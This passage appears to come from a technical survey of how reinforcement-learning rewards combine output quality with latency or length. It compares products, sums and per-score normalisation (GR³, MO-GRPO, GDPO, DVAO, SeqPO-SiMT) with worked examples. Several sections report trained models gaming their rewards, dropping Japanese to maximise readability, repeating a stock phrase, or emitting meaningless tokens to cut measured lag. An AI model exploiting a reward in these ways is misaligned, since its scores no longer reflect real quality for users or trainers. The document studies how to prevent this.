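| A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

With T = 8, B wins and D comes last. Each second removes about 12% of the reward, which is 0.11 for an output of quality 0.9 but only 0.01 for one of quality 0.1. A poor output therefore gains little from being faster, though only an output of quality zero gains nothing. When T falls below half a second, D overtakes C and wins, much as it did in the weighted sum at λ = 1.

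The logarithm of q × exp(−l/T) is ln q − l/T, so the product ranks outputs in the same order as a weighted sum that uses the logarithm of quality. The product also has gaps similar to those of the ordinary weighted sum, since no value of T makes the middle of the three outputs in the previous example best.

Multiplying the two scores also requires a quality score with a meaningful zero. MetricX runs from −25 to 0, and multiplying a negative score by a smaller speed factor raises it. A translation with a score of −4 would earn −3.6 with a speed factor of 0.9 and −2 with a factor of 0.5, so slower translations would earn more. Adding 25 to every score makes the scores positive but shrinks the relative differences in quality. Translations at −2 and −6 become 23 and 19, and a speed factor about a fifth higher is then enough to give the worse one the higher reward. In a weighted sum, adding a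 constant to every quality score doesn't change the differences between rewards.

### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer, whether because a longer chain of reasoning is slightly more likely to reach the right answer or because the reward model favours long replies. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, propose a product to prevent this. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), uses

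r = q × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / mean ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the rollout in tokens, mean ℓ is the average length in its group and α sets the strength of the penalty. They use α = 0.33 for mathematics and programming. A correct answer of average length then earns 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

Their case against additive penalties concerns what happens after GRPO subtracts the group mean. Let s be a length score that is higher for shorter answers. If the reward is q + λs, what remains after the subtraction is

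(q − mean q) + λ(s − mean s)

The length part has the fixed weight λ, whatever the quality. If the reward is the product q × s, what remains is

q(s − mean s) + mean s × (q − mean q) − cov(q, s)

where cov(q, s) is the covariance of the two scores in the group. The rollout's own quality now multiplies the length part, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

The difference is greatest when a question is so hard that every rollout fails. Suppose four wrong answers have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the designer subtracts λ times the length from each quality score. The quality scores are all 0, so length alone determines the advantages, which are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Making λ smaller doesn't help, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The model learns to write shorter answers to the questions that probably need the most reasoning. With the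 product, all four rewards are 0 and the group has no effect.

Li and colleagues found that an additive penalty lowered the task reward at every λ they tried, as the model quickly learned to write less. With the product, the task reward kept improving. Their main results compare GR³ with ordinary GRPO, which has no length term. Each cell gives the score, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The chat model has eight billion parameters and the other has seven billion.

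| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

GR³ shortened the answers in every row and raised scores in three of the four relative to GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter instead of spreading it over filler. The programming score fell slightly, so "without trade-offs" slightly overstates the result.

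When the quality score is either right or wrong, the product is equivalent to subtracting a length penalty from correct answers only, which is a quality gate. The product also provides a smooth version of this gate for graded scores, such as ratings of chat replies or translations. For chat, Li and colleagues first passed the reward model's score through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, which also solves the problem of negative scores.

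The divisor also matters. An earlier method divides length differences by the standard deviation of the lengths in the group. On easy questions the lengths hardly vary, so a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. In a test with a smaller model, one setting of that method cut MATH500 answers to 1,265 tokens and accuracy to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, yet still used more than 10,000 tokens on AIME problems. GR³ divides by the mean length instead, because the mean doesn't shrink towards zero when the lengths are similar.

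### What the rescaling gives up

GR³ has no absolute length target, so if every rollout in a group doubles in length, the ratios stay the same and so do the rewards. The conference summary of *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* presents this as an advantage, because hard problems get more room. It is a weakness in a live system, because listeners don't become more patient when a sentence is harder. GR³ also shortens outputs less than some other methods. On AIME 2024, DLER used 3,272 tokens, less than half as many as GR³, although its accuracy of 49.5% was below that of the untrained model.

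Some correct answers still lose probability. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, and one correct rollout has 12,000 tokens while the other 15 rollouts have 4,000 each. With α = 0.33, the long correct answer earns 0.53, which is below the group mean of 0.71, so training discourages it. Li and colleagues argue that no α prevents this when most of a group is correct, but their proof replaces the group mean with the mean of the correct answers, and the two are equal only when every answer is correct. In this example, α = 0.01 would keep the long answer above the group mean, but the length penalty would be very weak.

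They settle for protecting a typical good answer, one with the highest quality in the group and average length. In a short trial phase, they measure how often such an answer stays at or above the group mean, then choose the largest α that keeps this rate at 99.9% or higher. They discard groups where every rollout has the top quality score but the lengths differ, because the condition can't hold there. The model therefore gets no signal to be brief on questions it always answers correctly, where shortening is safest.

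Li and colleagues also say that the product removes the trade-off coefficient λ, but α has much the same effect. At α = 1, answers became much shorter, but accuracy improved little over the starting model. The right value depends on the task. For chat they used 0.00133, about 1/250 of the value for mathematics. At that setting, a reply of twice the average length loses only about 0.1% of its reward compared with an average one. Such a small penalty probably works because good replies get nearly equal scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

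A sum can also avoid pushing the model toward ever shorter outputs if its length term stops rewarding brevity below a certain length. *HOMURA* (Cui, Yu et al., 2026) trained a model to translate Mandarin video speech into text that fits the original time slot, as dubbing requires. The reward is a weighted sum of quality and length scores. For English, the length score is 1 when the translation has 0.8 to 0.9 times as many syllables as the source, and it falls smoothly outside that range. When the translations were converted to synthetic speech, their median duration was 1.02 times the slot, while ordinary language models overran by 32%. Unlike a product, this sum still gives nonsense of the right length the full length score, so the quality score has to be low enough to outweigh it.

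### Rewards with more than two terms

Latency is often one of several concerns. With its default weights, the router reward in *OrcaRouter* is

r = 1.0 × quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × latency − penalty for failures

Quality, cost and latency all run from 0 to 1. For cost and latency, 1 stands for a maximum that the operator sets, and anything above it counts as 1. The failure penalty is 0.5 if the provider refuses the request because of a rate limit, and 0.3 if the output has the wrong format.

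The cost term keeps the router from sending everything to the most expensive model, and the latency term does the same for slow ones. The failure term is needed because these two penalties can make a refusal score higher than an answer. An answer of quality 0.6 at maximum cost and latency scores −0.1, while a refusal that costs nothing and comes back instantly would score 0 without the failure term. The failure term lowers the refusal's score to −0.5. The caps ensure that a perfect answer always earns at least 0.3, but they also mean that a reply just over the latency maximum gets the same latency penalty as one that takes ten times as long.

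The published results provide little evidence about the latency weight. On the RouterArena benchmark, the developers set latency and failure penalties to zero unless they had measured them explicitly, so they mainly tested the trade between quality and cost. The router reached 75.5% accuracy at $1.00 per thousand queries, while sending every query to one cheap model, DeepSeek-chat, gave 70.3% at $0.10. Whether five points of accuracy justify ten times the cost depends on how much the operator is willing to pay for accuracy.

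Song and colleagues use six reward terms to train a spoken assistant that reasons while the user is asking a question. Every half second, the model either waits or writes a short note to itself. After the question ends, it writes one final note and then answers.

| Term | Weight | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Fluent but wrong answers |
| Valid format | 1 | Answering before the question ends, or skipping the final note |
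| Short final note | 1 | Leaving the reasoning until the user is waiting |
| Well-timed notes | 3 | Missing an important detail, or writing notes all the time |
| Useful notes | 1 | Vague or wordy notes |
| Consistent reasoning | 0.45 | Notes that don't support the answer |

A model rewarded only for correctness could listen to the whole question before it starts reasoning, while one rewarded only for speed could answer too early or write empty notes. The latency term subtracts 0.3 for each token after the sixth in the final note, up to a maximum of 3. Fixed rules determine nearly all of the score for the first four terms, and a judge model scores the last two.

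In this formula, an invalid format cancels every other term, so a correct answer can't make up for interrupting the user. The consistency score is multiplied by the correctness score, so a coherent argument for a wrong answer earns nothing extra. *Thinking-while-speaking* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers an assistant that reasons while its own speech is playing, likewise adds credit for fluent wording only when the final answer is correct. Its timing term gives each stretch of reasoning the most credit at a target length and none at 1.5 times that length, since overlong reasoning would leave a pause in the speech. Both designs use a sum for goals that have value on their own and a product for goals that are worthless without a correct answer.

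Song and colleagues trained versions with four, five and six reward terms, all starting from supervised models. Accuracy on synthetic speech rose from 66.1% for the supervised model to 68.5%, 69.2% and 70.3%. Latency improved only in the six-term version, which added the consistency term. The final note averaged 9.82 tokens for the supervised model, 10.87 with four terms (including the latency penalty), 10.94 with five and 8.99 with six, although the consistency term doesn't measure length. They added the terms in only one order, so the results can't separate the consistency term's effect from its interaction with the others. On 186 recordings of human speakers, the supervised model was the most accurate, at 68.8%, and the six-term version scored 65.1%, but the test is too small to rank them reliably.

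Each added term brings another weight to tune. GRPO-style training divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes almost nothing, and only their ratios matter. Two terms have one ratio, so trying three values takes three training runs. Six terms have five ratios, and trying every combination of three values for each would take 243 runs. Song and colleagues chose their weights by sweeps on validation data and found that the weights for well-timed notes and for the short final note had the largest effect on the balance between accuracy and latency. The format weight mattered little once it was large enough to keep the outputs valid.

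## Putting the two scores on one scale

In *OrcaRouter*, quality, cost and latency all run from 0 to 1, so their weights can be compared directly. In live translation, quality and lag have no common unit. COMET scores for different translations of one sentence often differ by a few hundredths, while their lags can differ by several words. If the designer subtracts the lag from the COMET score without rescaling either, the reward depends almost entirely on lag.

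### Weight times spread

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum in which w₁ multiplies quality and w₂ multiplies latency:

r = w₁q − w₂l

Once GRPO has subtracted the group mean, only the differences between rollouts remain, and the standard deviation σ measures their typical size. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the whole reward, σᵣ, which gives

advantage = (w₁σ_q / σᵣ) × z_q − (w₂σ_l / σᵣ) × z_l

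Here z is a group-normalised score, which is the score minus its group mean, divided by its group standard deviation. Both z scores have a standard deviation of exactly 1. The influence of each score depends on its weight times its standard deviation, and not on its mean.

The table works this out for four invented translations of one sentence, with lag measured by AL in words.

| Rollout | COMET | AL | COMET − AL | Advantage | z of COMET | z of AL | z difference, equal weights | z difference, weight 2 on quality |
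|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 9 | −8.14 | −1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.84 | 7 | −6.16 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.82 | 5 | −4.18 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.80 | 3 | −2.20 | +1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |

COMET has a standard deviation of 0.022 and AL has one of 2.24, so lag has about 100 times as much influence on the raw difference between them. That difference ranks the translations by speed alone, so training would favour D, the worst translation. The averages, 0.83 and 6, differ by a factor of only seven, so a designer who compared averages would badly underestimate the imbalance.

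After group normalisation, equal weights give all four translations the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. Raising the quality weight to 2, or even 1.01, ranks the translations by quality, because quality and lag are perfectly correlated in this example. The order reverses if the lag weight is larger. In real groups the two scores are less closely correlated, so the ranking changes more gradually as the weights change.

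The designer can get the same four ties without normalising. With a weight of 0.01 on AL, every rollout scores 0.77. The designer can instead write COMET on a scale of 0 to 100, as many papers do, and every rollout then scores 77. This change of units alone takes lag from 100 times the influence of quality to equal influence.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the scores are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the correlation between a score and the advantage is that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. If the scores are correlated, the formula also includes a covariance term, which can make a score's correlation with the advantage negative. In the table, COMET has a correlation of −1 with the advantage computed from the raw difference,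 so training on this group would lower quality.

### Four ways to rescale

Fixed-budget scaling divides each score by a number chosen before training. *OrcaRouter* divides by its operator's maximum cost and latency. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) have a judge model grade answers from 0 to 10 and rescale the grade to between 0 and 1. Minimum–maximum scaling sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. Group normalisation uses the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the table above. Running-average scaling divides each score by its typical size over recent training batches.

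The next table shows all four applied to two groups of lags, one in which a rollout has stalled and finishes 43 words behind, and one in which the rollouts are almost equally fast.

| Scaling | Lags of 3, 5, 7 and 43 words | Lags of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 10 words, capped at 1 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 |
| Minimum–maximum | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
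| Group mean and standard deviation | −0.70, −0.58, −0.45, +1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Running average of 6 words | 0.50, 0.83, 1.17, 7.17 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88 |

The fixed budget works for both groups. The stalled rollout gets the maximum penalty without changing the others' scores, and a difference of a tenth of a word stays small. But the designer has to know a suitable budget in advance. If every rollout runs more than 10 words behind, they all get the same latency score of 1, even if some are much slower than others.

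With minimum–maximum scaling, the stalled rollout makes the other three fall within a tenth of the range, so three words and seven get nearly the same score. In the second group, the same formula spreads a gap of 0.3 words across the full range.

Group normalisation has both problems, though outliers affect it less in larger groups. In a group of four, a single outlier raises the standard deviation to about 43% of its distance from the other rollouts, compared with about 24% in a group of 16. Larger groups don't help minimum–maximum scaling, because one outlier stretches the range by the same amount whatever the group size.

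A running average keeps small differences small, but it doesn't limit how much an outlier affects the reward. It also changes during training, so if the model becomes faster, a lag of the same number of words counts for more.

Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SignRAG*, use a running average to train a model that translates sign language from video. One reward measures translation quality with a metric such as BLEU. The other measures how much a set of retrieved example translations raised the model's confidence in its own output. They multiply the second reward by

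γ = running average of the quality reward's size / running average of the second reward's size

Multiplying AL by γ equalises the average sizes of the two rewards but not their spreads, so one can still have much more influence than the other. In the four-translation example, γ would be 0.83 / 6 = 0.14. AL would still have about 14 times the influence of COMET, and the translations would still be ranked by speed. A running average of the group standard deviations would correct this.

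On a Chinese sign-language test, BLEU was 31.2 before reinforcement learning, 32.0 with the quality reward alone and 32.9 with both rewards. The second reward therefore helped at this scaling, but the comparison doesn't show whether another scaling would have worked better.

A fixed budget or running average sets the relative weight of quality and latency, but GRPO still divides the combined reward by its standard deviation within the group. Slight differences in reward within a group can therefore produce advantages as large as those from wide differences.

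### When one score drowns out the other

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used two rewards, the learned translation metric BLEURT and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. In the run they plotted, jReadability varied more than BLEURT throughout training.

With ordinary GRPO, the Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. For example, it rendered one English sentence as "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which earned a near-perfect readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original's only 35.6% of the time.

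MO-GRPO normalises each score within the group and then adds them:

advantage = z of score 1 + z of score 2 + …

With this change, the same model reached 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.69 on readability, and the judge preferred it to the original 68.8% of the time. The other two models also had higher win rates with MO-GRPO than with GRPO, at 88.8% against 53.0% and 76.8% against 66.0%. The win rates are better evidence than the two scores, because training didn't directly optimise the judge's verdicts. Gains in the training scores were small, so MO-GRPO seems to have helped mainly by preventing the damage.

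The formula also removes the dependence on units. Multiplying COMET by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100, so the z scores stay the same. Ichihara and colleagues present this as an end to manual scaling. The weights are still a choice, though, and adding the z scores without weights makes one standard deviation of each score count equally. In the four-translation example, this equal weighting produced the ties.

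Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the imbalance inside the update itself.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems without an answer key. One reward was the share of rollouts that agreed on a final answer, and the other was the model's confidence in its own tokens. Adding the raw rewards and then normalising the sum made the gradient from the confidence reward 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from the agreement reward throughout training. Normalising each reward before adding them made the two gradients similar in size.

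The two runs differed only in the order of the two operations, so that order explains the difference in results. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at 69.4% with the raw sum and fell to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalisation, it peaked at 73.0% and had fallen to 67.2% by the same step. The imbalance was particularly harmful because the dominant reward was easy to exploit. A model trained on confidence alone ended up repeating a stock opening about working step by step, without giving an answer.

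### Normalising before or after adding

In *GDPO* (NVIDIA, ICML 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues also normalise each score before adding, but for a different reason. They object that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

The GDPO paper's example has two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The standard deviation is computed by dividing by one less than the number of rollouts.) GRPO gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better rollout now scores higher on both rewards. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the advantages grow from ±0.71 when one rollout is better on a single reward to ±1.41 when it is better on both.

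GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, has two steps:

1. Within each group, normalise every reward separately and add the results, with weights if desired.
2. Across the whole training batch, subtract the mean of these sums and divide by their standard deviation.

The second step keeps updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. With four uncorrelated rewards, for example, the sums have twice the spread of a single reward. The step divides every sum in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking within a group or the relative sizes of advantages across groups. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

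Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, where a model has to request an external program with the right name and parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and repeated each training run five times. The table gives the averages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

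| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher on both measures for both models, though only by 0.6 points on format for the larger one. Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO is a common remedy for its bias towards groups whose rewards hardly vary, and it also makes a win on both rewards count for more than a win on one. Yet GRPO without the standard deviation averaged 0% on format, which means that the model failed to learn the format in all five runs.

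Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to instability. The ranges of the rewards may also have contributed, since correctness can differ by six points between two rollouts and format by only one. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which puts the advantages in a group that differs only in format on the same scale as those in any other group. Without the division, such a group has little effect compared with groups that differ in correctness.

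### Ties move

In GDPO, the sum of normalised scores for quality and latency is

(w₁/σ_q)(q − mean q) − (w₂/σ_l)(l − mean l)

Within a group, the standard deviations are fixed, so combining the separately normalised scores still gives a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights w₁/σ_q and w₂/σ_l. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish rollouts with the same weighted sum and that separate normalisation generally can. But rollouts with the same reweighted sum still tie under separate normalisation. The four translations at the start all had different scores under the raw difference, but all tied after normalisation.

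With equal weights, GDPO gives every rollout zero advantage in one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, although they say the advantages would be nonzero. The three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so each has a total of 1. The second reward is one minus the first, so the two sets of z scores are exact opposites and cancel. The same happens in any group of two where one rollout is better and the other is faster. Each z score is ±0.71 whatever the size of the gap, so a trivial saving in time cancels a large gain in quality.

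When separate normalisation breaks a tie, the outcome depends on the rest of the group. The next table compares two groups of four rollouts, using the standard deviation from the earlier examples. A correct answer earns one point, and an answer within the length limit earns another.

| Rollout | Raw sum | One of four correct, two of four short enough | Two of four correct, one of four short enough |
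|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but too long | 1 | +0.73 | +0.42 |
| Wrong but short enough | 1 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

A long correct answer outscores a short wrong one when correct answers are rarer than short ones, but scores lower when short answers are rarer. The ranking changes even though the designer gave both rewards the same weight in both groups.

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce and treat a higher count as a finer training signal. The count is weak evidence because a new distinction can favour the wrong rollout, as the table shows. It also matters less for live translation, where COMET and AL are continuous and two rollouts seldom have exactly the same total. For such scores, separate normalisation helps mainly by correcting the difference in scale.

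With group normalisation, the exchange rate between quality and lag varies from sentence to sentence. If the z scores have equal weights, one word of lag is worth σ_q/σ_l of quality. This is 0.01 COMET points per word in the four-translation example, but 0.005 for a sentence whose translations differ half as much in quality but just as much in lag. A listener's patience doesn't vary this way. If the designer knows how much quality a second of delay is worth, fixed budgets express that better. Group normalisation is more useful when a score has no meaningful unit, or when its scale drifts during training.

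### A score that barely varies

Suppose the four translations had COMET scores of 0.860, 0.859, 0.858 and 0.857, with lags still ranging from nine words to three. Nobody could tell the translations apart in quality, and the differences may be noise in the metric. Their COMET z scores would still be the same as before, from +1.34 to −1.34. With equal weights, a difference of 0.003 COMET points would cancel a six-word reduction in lag.

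Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive how strongly the advantage responds to a small change in one raw score when the designer normalises each score separately:

sensitivity = (w/σ) × (1 − 1/G − z²/G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group and z is the rollout's normalised score. The bracket accounts for how changing one score also changes the group's mean and standard deviation. The main factor is w/σ, so reducing the standard deviation of the COMET scores from 0.02 to 0.001 makes the advantage 20 times as sensitive to an error in the metric.

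A reward that nearly every rollout already earns in full causes the same trouble. Under GRPO, once every rollout has the right format, they all get the same format reward, and subtracting the mean removes it entirely. This is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues argue. They train models to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in pictures, and they argue that such a reward dominates the total and dilutes the others.

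Normalising each reward separately, the fix Zhu and colleagues propose, gives more influence to a reward that nearly every rollout already earns. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format, their normalised format score is +0.26 and the remaining rollout's is −3.87. If half of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer with the wrong format then totals −2.87, far below the −0.74 for a wrong answer with the right format. Adding the raw rewards would have given both the same total. A designer who regards the format as essential may want the wrong answer to rank higher, but a correct answer would be penalised just as heavily for being the only one to exceed a length limit, even narrowly.

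GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which favours groups whose rewards hardly vary. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies this bias for groups of 16 rollouts that are each either right or wrong. On average, the division multiplies the update by 1.87 if the model succeeds half the time and by 3.16 if it succeeds 5% of the time. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calls the division unstable because it can produce very large or noisy updates. If quality and latency are normalised separately, a score that hardly varies can also be magnified until it outweighs the other.

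A larger constant in the divisor would limit this:

z = (score − group mean) / (σ + c)

Setting c, which is normally tiny, to about the smallest difference that matters, say 0.01 for COMET, would lower the top score in the nearly uniform group from +1.34 to +0.13, but in the original group only to +0.93. The designer would then have to choose c for each score, but c would have a plain meaning.

### Weighting by variance

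DVAO, short for Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, gives more weight to scores that vary more. Jiang and colleagues regard high variation within a group as a strong learning signal and low variation as noise. They normalise each score separately, then multiply its weight by its standard deviation and divide by the total of these products:

advantage = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

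Each σz is the raw score minus its mean, so the numerator is the raw weighted sum minus its mean and the ranking within a group is the same as in GRPO. For the four translations, with latency counted as a negative score, DVAO gives advantages from −1.32 for the best translation to +1.32 for the worst. DVAO doesn't correct for mismatched units, so the scores must already be on comparable scales. Jiang and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

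GRPO and DVAO differ in the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, which becomes very small when quality and latency almost cancel. Suppose COMET is on the 0–100 scale and the four combined rewards are 77.1, 77.0, 77.0 and 76.9. The top reward is only 0.1 above the mean, but GRPO turns that into an advantage of 1.41. DVAO divides by the sum of the two scores' separate standard deviations, about 4.5, so the same reward gets an advantage of 0.02. DVAO therefore shrinks the update almost to zero when the scores cancel but keeps it at full size when they agree.

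*CorrGRPO* (2026) also leaves the numerator unchanged. To keep a reward on a large scale from dominating GRPO's divisor, it replaces the covariances there with correlations, which don't depend on scale. This changes the weight given to a whole group, but it can't restore quality's influence on the ranking in a group where the combined reward already ranks the rollouts by latency.

Jiang and colleagues compared DVAO with the other methods on maths and tool calling. The second reward was for staying within a length limit in maths and for correct format in tool calling. All methods that used both rewards started from equal weights. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the share of outputs that met the length limit or had the correct format, both in percent.

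| Training | Maths, 4 billion parameters | Maths, 8 billion parameters | Tool calling, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 90.4 | 33.3 / 94.3 | 47.8 / 0 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9 / 77.8 | 52.6 / 63.5 | 52.3 / 0 |
| Add, then normalise | 39.0 / 96.4 | 46.3 / 98.7 | 58.4 / 76.4 |
| Normalise, then add | 38.8 / 96.2 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 44.3 / 68.0 |
| GDPO | 13.4 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 60.1 / 68.1 |
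| DVAO | 42.2 / 99.9 | 47.5 / 99.9 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

DVAO had the highest accuracy of the methods that used both rewards. Jiang and colleagues claim it had the highest average accuracy overall, but on maths with the larger model, training on accuracy alone scored five points higher than DVAO. DVAO ranks the rollouts in each group just as "add, then normalise" does, so its lead over that method must come from how much weight it gives each group. A plausible reason is that it reduces the influence of groups with conflicting rewards.

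The GDPO results are harder to explain. GDPO left both models far less accurate at maths than before training, although accuracy did not collapse in Liu and colleagues' own maths runs, which used different models. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, GDPO differs from "normalise, then add" only in the batch-wise step, which shouldn't change any ranking but can make updates larger. If nine groups in ten have no variation left, the standard deviation of the batch falls to about a third, and the advantages in the remaining groups triple. If those are mostly groups in which a few answers exceed the length limit, the updates would strongly favour short answers. This could account for the low accuracy and near-perfect length scores, but so could a difference in implementation.

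The methods also rest on different assumptions about what a large spread means. To separate signal from noise, Ichihara and colleagues ran a test in which the learner repeatedly picked one of 50 options. Each option had a hidden value, which three rewards measured with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so that the two partly conflicted. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the two rewards with less noise, while MO-GRPO improved on all three.

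In that test, the reward with the smallest spread was the most reliable, so giving it more influence helped. With the nearly identical translations, the small spread in COMET scores was noise, so giving COMET more influence would do harm. A designer can't distinguish these cases from a group's standard deviation. If the scorer is a judge model that samples its verdict, the designer can distinguish them by scoring the same output several times, because any variation between those scores is noise. COMET returns the same score every time, so the designer would have to compare its scores with human ratings to learn which differences are real.

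## How latency takes over the reward, and how a floor limits it

Normalising quality and latency within each group gives them the same spread, but the model can still learn to sacrifice everything else for speed. Xu and colleagues saw this happen with SeqPO-SiMT, their live-translation method, when they removed the latency floor, a small part of the reward that sets a value below which further speed earns nothing.

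### The SeqPO-SiMT reward and its results

Xu and colleagues published the method in the Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to a large computational-linguistics conference. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, to translate between English and Chinese in both directions. For each source sentence, the model produces five translations, with COMET as the quality score and AL as the latency score. The reward is

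r = λq − L

where q is the group-normalised COMET score, L is the group-normalised AL with the floor, and λ is the weight on quality, set to 2.

The table compares the supervised model with the same model after reinforcement learning, at a low-latency and a high-latency setting. AL is in words.

| Test set | COMET, low latency | AL, low latency | COMET, high latency | AL, high latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
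| Chinese–English, RealSI (informal speech) | 83.49 → 84.23 | 15.10 → 14.14 | 83.77 → 84.42 | 18.27 → 19.09 |
| Chinese–English, CoVoST | 82.75 → 83.95 | 14.63 → 12.91 | 82.85 → 84.10 | 16.08 → 14.93 |
| Chinese–English, news | 84.34 → 85.17 | 10.18 → 9.29 | 84.70 → 85.75 | 17.18 → 15.69 |
| English–Chinese, RealSI | 84.64 → 86.99 | 5.56 → 5.05 | 85.18 → 87.44 | 10.34 → 10.93 |
| English–Chinese, MuST-C (formal speech) | 86.75 → 87.55 | 5.71 → 5.00 | 86.92 → 87.72 | 9.68 → 9.51 |
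| English–Chinese, news | 85.54 → 87.41 | 5.02 → 4.43 | 86.28 → 87.78 | 10.60 → 10.32 |

COMET rose in all twelve comparisons, by about 1.3 points on average. AL fell in ten and rose in the other two, both on RealSI at high latency. The reductions were modest, mostly under a word and a half.

The paper's headline result is much larger, with 1.13 more COMET points and 6.17 fewer words of lag on English–Chinese news, but it compares the trained model at low latency with the supervised model at high latency. Changing the supervised model's settings can cut its lag by 5.58 words, with a loss of 0.74 COMET points. With both models at low latency, training added 1.87 points and cut lag by 0.59 words.

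GPT-4, which had no part in the reward, graded the translations from 0 to 100. At low latency, its grades for Chinese-to-English translations rose by 1.7 to 4.4 points. Professional interpreters who compared 100 of the Chinese–English RealSI translations also preferred the trained model's more often. GPT-4's low-latency grades for English-to-Chinese translations rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Gains this small may be noise, because the paper gives two GPT-4 grades for what appear to be the same MuST-C outputs, and they differ by up to 0.6 points.

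One Chinese–English example shows the better timing. The source arrives in four chunks and describes an encyclopedia with an electronic and a free online edition. The supervised model waits for the last chunk, then writes a sentence that mentions both editions but leaves out the encyclopedia. The trained model writes "This encyclopedia has both a digital version" after the third chunk and adds the online version after the fourth.

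The trained model also loses little by starting early. On MuST-C, it scored 87.55 at low latency and 87.74 when it translated whole sentences. But it didn't learn to keep very close to the speaker. To test Chinese–English translation at a lag of about four words, Xu and colleagues had to impose the wait-k rule. Under that rule, the trained model had a COMET score of 76.0 on RealSI and the supervised model 63.4, both far below their scores at a lag of 14 or 15 words.

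### Training with and without the floor

Without the floor, AL fell sharply during training until it was negative, and COMET kept falling too. Xu and colleagues read the outputs and found many meaningless tokens. These tokens lower AL because the formula counts each extra word as written ahead of the ideal translator.

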